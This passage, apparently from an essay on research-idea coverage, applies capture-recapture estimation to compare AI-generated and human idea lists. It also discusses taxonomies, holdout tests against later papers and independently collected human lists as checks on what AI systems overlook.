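The first run produced 60 ideas, and 80% of the second run's ideas repeat them. This suggests that the first run found 80% of all the ideas, for a total of 60/0.8 = 75. The two runs together contain 70 different ideas, so only five seem to be missing. But only 30% of the human team's ideas match the first run's, which gives an estimate of 60/0.3 = 200 and leaves 105 ideas that neither the first run nor the human team found.

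The difference arises because two runs of one model have the same tendencies. Suppose the subject has 200 ideas, but the model can produce only 75 of them. If each run picks evenly from those 75, the two runs should share 60 × 50/75 = 40 ideas, as in the table. The estimate of 75 is then correct for the model but far too low for the subject. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) describes the same error in public health, where a person on one list is often more likely to be on another, so the method underestimates the total.

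Using a different company's model may not be enough to avoid this. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Claude and Gemini each chose 300 combinations of three concepts in separate sessions, and 4.95% of the distinct combinations appeared on both lists. From this overlap, the formula gives a total of at most about 3,200, although the list of concepts allows 3.35 million. When each model's prompt included its own earlier choices, the overlap fell to 1.60% and the estimate rose to at most about 9,500. Many of the 3.35 million combinations surely make no sense, but changing the prompt can't have tripled the number of sensible ones, so the estimate mostly reflects which combinations the models tend to choose.

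Human teams aren't fully independent of the model either, because the model learned from human writing and the team has read much of the same literature. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents worked on the questions behind two existing papers, and an author of each paper said the agents' hypotheses resembled their own first approaches. If a human team and a model share twice as many ideas as independent lists would, the true total in the example is 400 instead of 200.

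The estimate can also be too high. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) considers lists that each cover a different part of a population. If the human team specialises in interpretability and the model mostly proposes training methods, their lists will share few ideas even when the total is small. Missed matches have the same effect. If the lists really had 25 ideas in common, but differences in wording hid ten of them, the estimate would be 200 instead of 120.

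More lists help only up to a point. With three lists, a researcher can allow for some dependence between pairs by counting the ideas that appear on each combination of lists. Estimating how many ideas appear on none of them still requires an assumption. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) points out that independence between lists is impossible to test and can be implausible. Measuring characteristics that affect which items get onto a list allows a weaker assumption, but some assumption is still needed.

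A range may reflect the uncertainty better than a single total. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) shows how to calculate one from limits on how strongly the lists depend on each other. In a simple case, suppose experts think the model and the human team share between one and three times as many ideas as independent lists would. The total then lies between 200 and 600, before allowing for chance. The width of the range depends on the experts' judgement, and the range still excludes ideas that neither people nor models could produce.

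### Several unlike maps

Sorting the same ideas in several ways makes differences between them harder to miss. One map could sort them by topic, another by mechanism, a third by kind of claim, and a fourth by what must be true for the idea to work. Replacing one idea with another then leaves every score unchanged only if the two ideas match on all four.

Combinations of categories can reveal more than the separate lists do, as they did with tasks and methods in *IdeaTaste*, but their number grows quickly. The 200 task tags and 268 method tags in the human papers allow 53,600 pairs, and people used about 5% of them. It is therefore normal for most pairs to be unused, and someone has to judge which of those are worth exploring.

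The maps also need to come from different sources, because four taxonomies by the same model may all leave out the same distinction. The map of assumptions is the hardest to make, because papers rarely state what everyone in a field believes. Asking experts to name a discovery that would invalidate each project could help, but they can name only discoveries they can imagine.

### Withheld agendas and later discoveries

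Researchers can test a taxonomy by removing a category and checking whether a labeller detects the gap. For example, they could remove "debate" from the Shallow Review's list of agendas and ask the labeller to sort the six outputs listed under it along with other work. If the labeller spreads those six among neighbouring agendas without flagging anything unusual, it would probably do the same with outputs from a new agenda. Repeating this for every agenda would show how often the procedure detects a missing category. However, a language model used as the labeller may know debate from its training and recognise it more easily than a new agenda.

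Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing a generator on finished research from after its training data ends, since the answers are known but the model hasn't seen them. *The Alien Space of Science* ran a similar test. Its best overall ranking found 762 combinations from 2025, but 733 of them had already occurred together in earlier papers. The other 29 were among 1,411 entirely new combinations, of which another setting found 40 and chance would find about 12. The method can therefore anticipate some new work, but its overall success came almost entirely from familiar combinations.

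Later papers are a demanding standard, and not always the right one. On *IdeaTaste*'s main score for matching ideas, human papers from 2026 scored 10.5% to 13.9% against one another, depending on the field, and AI proposals averaged about 18% of the human score. A higher score also didn't mean higher quality, since Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but reviewers gave it the lowest ratings. Training on the 2026 papers doesn't seem to explain the high scores, because the two models trained before 2026 matched more human ideas than the four newer ones.

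Later papers reflect what researchers chose to pursue, so a good idea that everybody neglected still gets no credit. These papers are also becoming less independent of AI systems as more researchers use such systems. If many scientists adopt a system's suggestion, it will appear in the later literature, and the system will seem to have predicted it.

### Independent human lists

A list of ideas that people write before seeing any from AI can reveal gaps that comparing models with each other would not. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had each published on the relevant kind of misbehaviour. The concept had to be the researcher's own, but researchers could use AI assistants to search for papers and write up the idea. The ideas are therefore a fair sample of how people now work, but a less independent check on what AI systems overlook. Collecting a short description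 of each idea before the researcher uses any AI tool would make the check more independent.

Existing lists take less work to use but have their own omissions. Arb Research says that its review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which someone can already write a paper. The review relies on public information and leaves out most work on misuse and policy. An AI system trained on papers will tend to favour the same legible problems, so its list could closely match the review even if both omit the field's least developed questions.

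Interviews with researchers and notes from abandoned projects could fill some of these gaps. People from neighbouring fields would share fewer of the specialists' assumptions, but would also propose more ideas that specialists have already tried and dropped without publishing.
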